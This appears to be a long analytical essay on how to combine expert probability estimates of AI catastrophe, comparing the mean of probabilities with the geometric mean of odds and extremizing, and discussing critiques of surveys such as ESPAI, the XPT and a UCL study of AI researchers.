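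Large groups of confident respondents are harder to dismiss. If 5% of the people in a survey answer 100%, the mean can't be below 5%, and defending that floor requires a 5% chance that they are right. That may be too generous, since someone who claims to be certain about an unprecedented event is probably overconfident. ESPAI's mean was only 9% when respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which is another reason for caution. An analyst can give the highest answers less weight, but then has to justify the weights, because a weighted mean can fall anywhere between the lowest answer and the highest depending on which weights are chosen.

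## The case for the geometric mean of odds

An analyst who doesn't want to defend a set of weights can instead average the answers on a different scale. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts. Sevilla cited its track record on questions with known outcomes, and argued that it uses the information in very low answers and lets a group respond to new evidence as one rational person would.

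When Sevilla simulated sets of ten forecasts, the geometric mean of odds and the mean of probabilities were usually within 3 percentage points of each other if the forecasts lay between 10% and 90%. The gap could reach 18 points if the forecasts ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, and estimates of AI catastrophe span an even wider range.

### The information in a very low answer

The mean hardly moves when a very low answer becomes lower still. Its defenders like this, but Sevilla sees it as throwing information away. Suppose an unsure outsider gives an event a probability of 10%, and an insider with privileged information gives it 1 in 1,000. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, while the mean stays at about 5%.

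Critics object that the example works only because we know who the insider is. Neither formula uses that fact, and anyone who knows it should give the insider more weight under either formula. The example supports the geometric mean of odds only if people who give extreme answers tend to know more.

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation in which the probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, until the matter is settled. Each expert looks once, at a random moment, and reports the probability then. Those who look later know more, and their answers tend to be further from 50%. Averaging the log-odds gives these experts more influence, and it beat averaging the probabilities across a wide range of settings. But every expert in the simulation is perfectly calibrated and has moved away from 50% only because of news, whereas a researcher who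 puts the probability of extinction at one in a million may have started there and learned nothing since.

The rule also works well if everyone perceives the same true log-odds with some random error, because the errors tend to cancel out. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, find this model implausible because it requires a hidden true probability that every forecaster can somehow perceive, and it treats their disagreements as small mistakes in applying the same methods to the same data.

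### Why odds rather than raw probabilities

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves doesn't work. If two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 50%, the geometric mean is √(0.1 × 0.5), or 22.4%. Their chances of no catastrophe are 90% and 50%, whose geometric mean is 67.1%. The two means add up to about 89%, but they should add up to 100% because catastrophe either happens or doesn't.

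The remedy is to divide each result by their total, which gives 25% and 75%. Statisticians call this renormalising. With odds, the step is unnecessary. The experts' odds are 1/9 and 1, the square root of their product is 1/3, and odds of 1/3 are a probability of 25%. This always works for a yes-or-no event, because odds are a ratio and the total cancels out:

pooled odds = √(p₁p₂) / √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

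The geometric mean of odds also gives consistent results whether a survey asks for the probability of catastrophe or of its absence. Switching the question only changes the sign of each expert's log-odds, so the two pooled probabilities add up to 100%. The arithmetic mean of probabilities has this symmetry too, so the symmetry is a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to the geometric mean of probabilities, but not to the arithmetic mean.

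The squared-error argument for the mean has a counterpart for the geometric mean of odds. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes another common way to score forecasts, the logarithmic score. Here the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Picking one of these two experts at random gives an expected penalty of 1.498 if the catastrophe happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. A forecast of 25%, the geometric mean of odds, cuts both by 0.11, and no other forecast guarantees as large a cut. The mean, 30%, cuts the first by 0.29 but the second by only 0.04.

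Which rule is better still depends on which score is chosen. When the event happens, the logarithmic score penalises a forecast of 0.01% much more than one of 1%, while squared error penalises them almost equally. People who care about the difference between 0.01% and 1% therefore have a reason to pool on the log-odds scale.

### External Bayesianity

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating each expert's probability on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pooled probability. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, credits Madansky with the first study of this property, in 1964. *Externally Bayesian Groups* explains the underlying idea, which is that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability.

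Suppose two forecasters have odds o₁ and o₂ and agree that the new evidence is K times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster multiplies their odds by K, the likelihood ratio.

Update, then pool: √(K·o₁ × K·o₂) = K × √(o₁ × o₂)

Pool, then update: K × √(o₁ × o₂)

For example, suppose the forecasters say 1% and 20%, and K is 3. Updating first gives 2.9% and 42.9%, which pool to 13.1%. Pooling first gives 4.8%, which also updates to 13.1%. With the mean of probabilities, the order matters, since updating first gives 22.9% and pooling first gives 26.0%.

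Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, the only pooling rules with this property are weighted versions of geometric pooling. If all experts get equal weight, the only such rule for a yes-or-no event is the geometric mean of odds.

Supporters of the mean think the property is the wrong requirement, because new evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. In the example, the evidence was about 1.37 times as likely under the 20% forecast as under the 1% forecast. If one of the forecasters is right and we began with equal trust in both, the weight on the first should rise from 50% to 57.9%. The weighted mean of the two updated forecasts is then 26.0%, the same as if we had pooled first and then updated. So the mean does have the property if the weights are updated along with the probabilities.

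Sevilla answered that analysts should reweight experts when they learn something about their reliability, but that pooling alone provides no such information. This is true of a single survey, but external Bayesianity matters mainly when forecasts are updated over time, and analysts can then also see how well each expert anticipated events.

The proof also requires everyone to agree on the likelihood ratio, K, and AI researchers often don't. One may read a model's misbehaviour in a test as a warning, while another sees a problem that the testers usefully caught. If K differs from person to person, there is no agreed way to update the pooled figure, and the proof doesn't apply.

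### More than two outcomes

Using odds avoids renormalising only when there are two outcomes. With more, the analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then divides each mean by their sum. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that this defines a pooled probability only relative to a chosen partition (a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen), so a different partition can give a different probability.

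Here is an invented example with two experts who divide 100% among three outcomes.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Second expert | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Mean of probabilities | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Geometric pool | 4.9% | 4.9% | 90.2% |

Both experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 20%, so every rule would return 20% if they were asked a yes-or-no question about it. If they were asked about the three outcomes instead, the geometric pool would give a 9.8% chance of catastrophe, less than half of either expert's estimate.

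The arithmetic mean gives 20% in both cases. It has the marginalisation property, which means that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. The geometric pool lacks this property. With equally weighted experts, asking about the alternatives to an outcome in more detail can raise that outcome's pooled probability but never lower it, as noted in the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*. A survey that splits catastrophe into several kinds but leaves "no catastrophe" whole can therefore lower the pooled probability of catastrophe but never raise it.

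Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that marginalisation is equivalent to requiring that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities individuals give that event. This prevents anyone from manipulating the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. If there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that meet this requirement and also adopt the experts' opinions when they all agree completely.

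But Dietrich and List also doubt that the requirement makes sense for every event. They see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on its members' probabilities for "snow or wind" and not on their probabilities for snow and wind separately. The two experts above agree on 20% for opposite reasons, and each thinks the other's main route to disaster has only a 1% chance. If both are right about the other's route, the total risk is 2%. So a pooled figure below 20% isn't absurd, although nobody could tell why from a survey that asked only about catastrophe in general.

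*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that no pooling rule can satisfy external Bayesianity, respect for unanimous opinions and independence from other events all at once. Geometric pooling fails marginalisation, but this does not matter for a single yes-or-no question about extinction. For a question like ESPAI's, with five outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%, an analyst who uses geometric pooling should fix the list of outcomes before seeing the answers and expect a different list to give a different figure.

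### Half the evidence

Pettigrew and Weisberg also ask how well geometric pooling recovers the evidence behind people's opinions. In one special case, it does so perfectly. Two people who start with the same beliefs watch different tosses of a coin, then state a probability for every possible sequence. If one saw heads on the first toss and the other saw tails on the second, the geometric pool gives heads then tails a probability of 1. The mean gives that sequence a probability of only a third, and the rest goes to sequences that one of them has ruled out.

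Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, call the conditions for such a match restrictive. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that other rules also pass this test, and that people who can list a probability for every sequence might as well tell each other what they saw.

The result is less impressive when people pool their opinions about how biased the coin is. Suppose one person has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and another has seen 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. If they started with the same beliefs, the geometric pool of their opinions is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This has the right proportion of heads but reflects only half the evidence. With fifty people, the pool would reflect only a fiftieth of the combined evidence.

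The loss comes from taking the square root. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root, then renormalising, recovers all the evidence. But if the same people pool more than once this way, each round counts the old evidence again. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, two people toss a coin twice each, pooling after each toss, and see one head in four tosses altogether. If they pool without the root, they end up believing what they would after two heads in six tosses.

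Dietrich and List likewise favour geometric pooling when opinions rest on shared information and multiplicative pooling when they rest on private information.

### Extremizing

Many forecasters use a compromise between these two rules, which they call extremizing. They multiply the average log-odds by a factor *a* greater than one, or equivalently raise the pooled odds to the power *a*:

extremized log-odds = a × average log-odds

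A pooled probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19 and base-ten log-odds of −1.279. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, which sounds like a modest adjustment, gives −1.918. That corresponds to odds of about 1 to 83 and a probability of 1.2%, about a quarter of the original.

The factor is hard to estimate. *Aggregating forecasts* estimates the value that minimised squared error in one dataset at between 1.161 and 3.921. Applied to a probability of 5%, the lower end gives 3.2% and the upper end about 1 in 100,000.

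Satopää and colleagues use an example to show why the right factor depends on how much information the forecasters share. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, tosses it, and gets heads. Anyone who sees this toss should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If two forecasters both say 2/3 because they saw the same toss, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw separate tosses of that coin, it is 4/5, which corresponds to a factor of two. Someone who has only the two forecasts can't tell which combined answer is correct.

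Another reason for extremizing, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), is that random errors push the mean of probabilities towards 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. The paper adds that this arguably doesn't happen to the mean of the log-odds. An analyst who already averages log-odds therefore has less to correct.

The direction of the adjustment also depends on the starting point. The formula above moves every answer away from 50%, which makes sense if the experts started at 50% before seeing any evidence. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) instead move the average away from the prior, the estimate people would make without special information. Suppose AI experts started with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and their evidence raised the pooled figure to 5%. Extremizing away from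 1% on the log-odds scale, again by a factor of 1.5, raises the figure to 10.7%, while extremizing away from 50% lowers it to 1.2%. Nobody knows which starting point to use for an event that has never happened.

Neyman and Roughgarden studied plain averages of numerical estimates, assuming that each extra expert adds less information than the one before. In that setting, they recommend extremizing the average by a factor that approaches 1.73 as the number of experts grows. Sevilla, who had been hesitant about extremizing, tentatively adopted this factor for log-odds but acknowledged that the theory might not carry over. With 50% as the starting point, a factor of 1.73 would turn 5% into 0.6%. Neyman and Roughgarden also find that without a known prior, no method can do much better than averaging in the worst case.

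### Do AI risk experts hold separate evidence?

Extremizing is easiest to justify when each forecaster has information that the others lack. In a forecast of an election abroad, one person may have read the local polls, another may know the candidates and a third may have studied similar elections. If all three doubt that a candidate will win, each for a different reason, their reasons together justify more doubt than any one of them does alone.

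Much of the case for and against AI catastrophe is public. Researchers who worry about it tend to cite the same arguments about power-seeking systems, and many sceptics share a few objections. If fifty people say 2% after reading the same essay, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. The XPT was designed so that participants read each other's reasons, which makes their information even more alike.

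Experts also have some private evidence. People inside AI companies see systems before the public does, and specialists in biology or computer security know things about particular routes to disaster that most machine-learning researchers don't. But no study cited here has measured how much AI risk experts' evidence overlaps. Sevilla advises checking which extremizing factor would have worked on a community's past questions, but no questions about human extinction have resolved. The safest choice is therefore a factor of one, which means not extremizing.

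### Confident sceptics and Sevilla's exceptions

The larger the group, the less one extremely small answer pulls down the geometric mean of odds. In a survey with 1,321 answers, one person who says one in a trillion instead of one in a million lowers the pooled odds by only about 1%. Among nine people, the same change would cut them by almost four fifths. A bloc of sceptics, however, has a large effect in a group of any size. If a tenth of the respondents say one in a billion instead of one in a million, the pooled odds halve.

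One reply is that such answers deserve their influence. A well-calibrated forecaster would say one in a million only with very good reason, and should be willing to bet at those odds. Ignoring the number would discard that reason. This argument is persuasive when the answer comes from someone with a record of careful forecasting, but less so when a scientist builds a model, gets one in a trillion and reports that without allowing for the almost certainly far greater chance that the model is wrong.

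Sevilla accepted part of the objection and soon listed exceptions. The mean of probabilities is better when forecasts rest on incompatible assumptions, for example when one forecast for the arrival of transformative AI assumes that it will grow out of today's methods and another assumes that it will come from emulated brains. If the data include badly calibrated outliers, Sevilla recommended excluding them and taking the geometric mean of odds of the rest or, if that isn't possible, using a rule that resists outliers, such as the median. Sevilla also encouraged analysts to report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey of the field, likewise concludes that no single strategy suits every occasion.

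These exceptions apply to much of a survey about AI catastrophe. Respondents disagree partly because they start from incompatible assumptions, and most have no track record that would show who is badly calibrated. The analyst therefore has to judge outliers by the answers themselves, which amounts to deciding in advance which answers are reasonable. In the earlier example of nine answers, excluding the lowest and the highest raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 2.0%.

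## The case against publishing a single figure

Every pooling rule requires the analyst to make a judgement that the answers can't settle, such as how much weight a confident expert deserves. Some critics think the answers aren't real estimates to begin with, so no formula can turn them into one. Others accept the answers but would publish all of them without a summary figure.

Even people who give a probability may doubt that it means much. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes a BBC interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

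### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, make the fullest argument against using these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a model of how the event would come about, or personal judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

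Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the questions forecasters are most unsure about.

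A good model can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed a large asteroid impact, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. A model like the six-step one that Bates used doesn't solve the problem, because every input is somebody's guess.

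That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the XPT the best exercise of its kind, but after months of trying to persuade each other, its participants still disagreed enormously about the probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

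Narayanan and Kapoor say that participants' reasons were mostly speculation, not the output of quantitative models. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

### Why a track record doesn't settle it

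We can trust a good election forecaster without knowing how they reach their numbers, because we can check their past predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for extinction, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to something so different, and exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score under the usual scoring rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under squared error. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically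 undetectable".

That conclusion is too strong. The required numbers of questions are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score. The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, so a test of only such events would need about a thousand questions. Even then, someone would have to show that skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

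The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Philip Tetlock, an XPT organiser, uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of the smaller disasters. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

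### Errors that everyone shares

Shendruk dismisses pooling as "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Narayanan and Kapoor give a statistical reason for the same doubt, that most forecasters might share the same biases. Averaging cancels errors only if they differ from person to person. For ESPAI's general extinction question, the random error in the mean is only about 0.6 points. But if a shared bias makes everyone's answer 10 points too high, the mean is also 10 points too high, and surveying more people won't correct it.

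Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the shared error is upward. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about AI. In some circles, a high p(doom) also signals commitment to the cause. They acknowledge that experts may have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but set those aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That political principle is not evidence of whether the answers are too high or too low.

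One of their examples may not be a bias. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who puts 0% on something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is rational for an unsure forecaster to report the high end of their range. In a footnote, they say more exactly that the forecaster has an incentive to report the mean of the range. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 2% would report about 1%, which is also what the law of total probability requires.

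### What governments do with the number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though not to forecasting it as an academic activity. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, has to justify the harm to the people and companies that lose out, and it can't do that with a number nobody can explain. The problem is worse because billions of lives are at risk, so even a 1% chance could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

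People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered a p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times smaller. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a similar gap between AI labs, where 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and the public, who hear a safety alarm because almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

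Narayanan and Kapoor would rather "cut the charade of quantification" and have experts state their concern in words. But words can be even vaguer than numbers. A figure of 15% can reassure one person and terrify another, and "a serious risk" is unlikely to be read more consistently. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, discusses why qualitative language alone is inadequate for expressing uncertainty, but agrees that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that extinction by AI is one of those topics.

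Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. Their main point is that the probabilities given for AI catastrophe have no support, and some replies to their essay miss it. In the podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024), the host accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities for unique or rare events are useful and can inform policy.

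A comment by Aryeh Englander on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, is harder to answer. They assert in the essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Englander asks how anyone can be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander thinks the policies should also help if it is high.

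### A survey that asked for no probabilities

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), who found that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk, did not ask for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they object that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for the probability of one catastrophe hides how unsure researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

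The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey was open for about a month in the summer of 2024. In that time 7,595 people started it and 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 responses.

Many of the questions came from surveys of the British public, so that the team could compare researchers with the public. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. Existential risk was at 3.4%, or about 125 people.

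The ranking depends on how the team drew the categories. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" were separate from existential risk and together got another 7%. Combined, the four could reach 10.4%, about level with malicious use. But anyone who merges these should also merge the categories related to malicious use, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's account that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

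The answers are also getting old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

### Why 3% and 5% can't be compared

The UCL survey's 3% is a share of people, while ESPAI's 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gave. Comparing the two figures is therefore little help in judging whether the surveys roughly agree or whether UCL found less concern.

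Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry more about misinformation, which they see every day. Their median is 5%, and none of them names extinction as their greatest worry. If instead three researchers put the chance at 90% and name extinction as their greatest worry, while the other 97 put the chance at zero, the median is zero even though 3% name extinction.

People asked for their greatest worry have to rank their worries, and the ranking depends on how bad and how close each problem seems as well as how likely it is. Thousands of people could rank extinction second without it appearing in the results. The UCL answers show that existential risk isn't what most AI researchers worry about first, but not that researchers think it is unlikely.

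### The dispute over the UCL sample

AI Impacts criticised the UCL survey in October 2025, after the team had published its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but before the 2026 paper. It put the UCL response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. It also wrote that the team didn't appear to report any efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, wasn't transparent about how it chose the survey population, and had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys.

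O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. A lower figure for the same survey counts only the 4,260 people in the final analysis. ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so it is fairer to compare it with the 7.6%. ESPAI's rate is still about twice as high. The gap is wider for people who finished, at 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for UCL.

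The 2026 paper deals with some of the other criticisms. It explains where the names came from and says the team analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form, so missing consent may explain the 1,058 exclusions, although the paper doesn't give a breakdown. It also notes that a similar survey of AI scientists had a response rate of 8%, and that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part. Its only direct reply to AI Impacts is a footnote that calls the AI Impacts post "an interesting response" on both surveys' methods.

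### Thomas Dietterich's refusal

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take the 2023 ESPAI. He read the questions and declined, telling Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Dietterich thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

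Others doubt that premise too. In the UCL survey, 24% of researchers disagreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 5% of those who agreed. If people like Dietterich skip a survey because of its premises, the respondents may well be more worried than the profession as a whole.

The objection doesn't apply equally to all of ESPAI's questions, though. The five-outcome question includes the assumption about high-level machine intelligence, but the three extinction questions don't. A researcher who thinks nobody will ever build such machines could therefore give extinction a very low probability.

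Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and wanted funding for research into each risk and benefit instead. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, similarly warns that collecting expert judgements on any subject shouldn't become a cheap alternative to doing the science.

Dietterich's absence therefore reflects an opinion, although it affects the response rate in the same way as an unread email. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't take part either, but only because she generally ignores strangers' emails asking for more work. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven also objected to the survey's "baseless speculation about human extinction", but had already taken part and later regretted it.

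Nobody knows how many refusals are like Dietterich's. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they didn't want to take the survey. Twelve used it, and two of them gave reasons related to their opinions about AI. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly half. Counting such people as answering 0% would also be wrong, because rejecting a question isn't the same as giving a low probability.

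### Publishing the whole distribution

A milder position is to publish the answers without summarizing them in one number, much as Bates preferred the full distribution to the 1.6% headline figure. For ESPAI's general extinction question, a report might give the shares of respondents who answered at least 10%, 20% and 70%.

The case against a single figure is strongest when experts fall into separate camps. The two XPT medians in the table above average 1.7%, which is more than four times the superforecasters' median and little more than half the AI experts' median, so it describes neither group well.

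Climate researchers have faced the same problem. In *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM Application to Climate Sensitivity*, Ha-Duong (2008) used the opinions of 16 experts on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Ha-Duong sorted the experts into schools of thought, combined the opinions within each school, and then combined the schools using a weaker rule, which assumed only that at least one of them was right. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that it may be best to work out separately how each differing judgement affects the decision instead of combining them.

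To do this for AI risk, researchers would need to know why people disagree, and they can't learn that from a list of percentages. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examines where AI experts agree and disagree, and measures how convincing they find different accounts of how AI could cause a disaster.

Leaving out the summary figure does no harm if every camp would make the same decision. The precaution in the earlier example, which costs 50 units and prevents a loss of 1,000, is worth buying if the risk is above 5%. If one camp says 8% and another says 30%, both would buy it. If they say 0.4% and 30%, the decision depends on how much weight each camp deserves, and choosing those weights is a form of pooling. A researcher who publishes only the distribution leaves readers to choose the weights themselves. Journalists and campaigners may also pick their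 own headline figure from it, as some already do with ESPAI.

### Katja Grace's replies

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, wrote AI Impacts' two defences of publishing unreliable guesses. The first is that the guesses disprove the claim that nobody in AI is worried about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't affect this defence, because a survey can directly measure what researchers think. Even if all the probabilities were baseless, 47% of respondents would still have answered 10% or more to the general question.

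But this is a reason to publish the answers, not to pool them. The share of researchers who are worried disproves the claim as well as a median does. The roughly 125 people in the UCL survey who named existential risk as their greatest worry also disprove it, even though the survey didn't ask them for a probability.

Grace's second reason is that policy already rests on guesses. A government is betting that the harms will be small if it rushes a technology, and that they could be large if it regulates the technology carefully. If officials reject the precaution described above to save money, they are acting as if the risk were below 5%, even if nobody writes that number down. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that work across a range of risks. This approach helps with cheap measures that have other benefits, but much less with a decision such as whether to halt AI development, where going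 ahead is also a bet.

This shows that somebody has to guess, but not that AI researchers guess better than officials. Grace's view that they often do is plausible, but less convincing if the researchers share a bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor would show policymakers forecasts that come with a clear explanation of their evidence and methods, so that officials can judge whether the reasons are good enough. They praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that present only aggregate numbers.

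## What a don't-know, a range or a refusal tells us

Someone who doubts that anyone can give a meaningful probability of AI catastrophe may still take a survey, and write "no idea", "10% to 50%" or "under 20%" where the form asks for a number. Analysts then have to decide whether to treat the reply as missing information or as an opinion. "No idea" contains almost no information about the probability, but "under 20%" rules out most of the scale, so deleting it loses information.

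### No box for "don't know"

Each extinction question on AI Impacts' 2022 ESPAI questionnaire is a single sentence followed by an empty box and a percent sign, with no "don't know" option. The only explicit way to decline any question is the "Don't want to say" option for where respondents did their undergraduate degree. The 2023 questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

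A researcher without an estimate could leave the answer box empty, type words into it, or make up a number. Grace and colleagues report that on average 96% of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it. This doesn't show that 96% had an estimate, because typing a guess is as quick as typing "no idea".

Respondents could skip every question except the one that asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. Someone with no view might have given each outcome 20%. The median answer for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%, so this can't have been very common, but anyone who did it raised the mean.

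### Which way the cleaning rules push

Deleting "no idea" answers limits the result to people who gave a number. This does no harm if the others would have given similar numbers when pressed. Deleting an answer like "negligible" is worse because the respondent clearly meant a low probability, so leaving it out raises the pooled figure, just as leaving out "very likely" would lower it.

Grace and colleagues record "<20" as 20, which always overstates the answer because the respondent meant a lower number. If one of the nine experts in the earlier example believed 1% but wrote "<20", the rule would record 20%.

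| Treatment of "<20" | Median | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as 1%, the expert's real view | 5% | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Deleted | 7.5% | 21.9% | 1.4% |
| Counted as 10%, the midpoint | 10% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Counted as 20% | 10% | 21.7% | 1.9% |

Every way the analyst can treat such a reply makes the group look more worried than it is. In a survey with 1,321 answers, one such reply could change the mean by at most 0.015 percentage points, so the choice of treatment matters mostly for small panels.

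If an analyst also recorded ">10" as 10, the figure would be too low. A sceptic who wrote "<20", recorded as 20, would then count as twice as worried as an alarmed colleague who wrote ">10".

On the questions about dates, counting "never" as 100 million years makes the forecast later than deleting it would. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number of years made no difference. They turn each person's answers into a curve showing the probability that a milestone has happened by each year, then average the curves. Someone who says "never" adds almost nothing to the probability for 2047, whether the analyst writes 100 million years or a billion. If they had averaged the dates instead, one "never" among a thousand answers, counted as 100 million years, would have added 100,000 years to the mean.

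Some corrections to survey answers are harmless. For example, when a few respondents typed a year such as 2033 where the question asked for a number of years, Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023.

### A respondent who answered in ranges

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first gave the cause as too little technical safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Among the 44 people who replied, the mean answer was about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

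One of them answered with ranges, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second. Bensinger's chart showed each person's two answers as a single point, and left this person off. An analyst who wanted to include the ranges could have turned each into a single number in several ways.

| Range | Lower end | Midpoint | Geometric mean of the odds at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
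| 10% to 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

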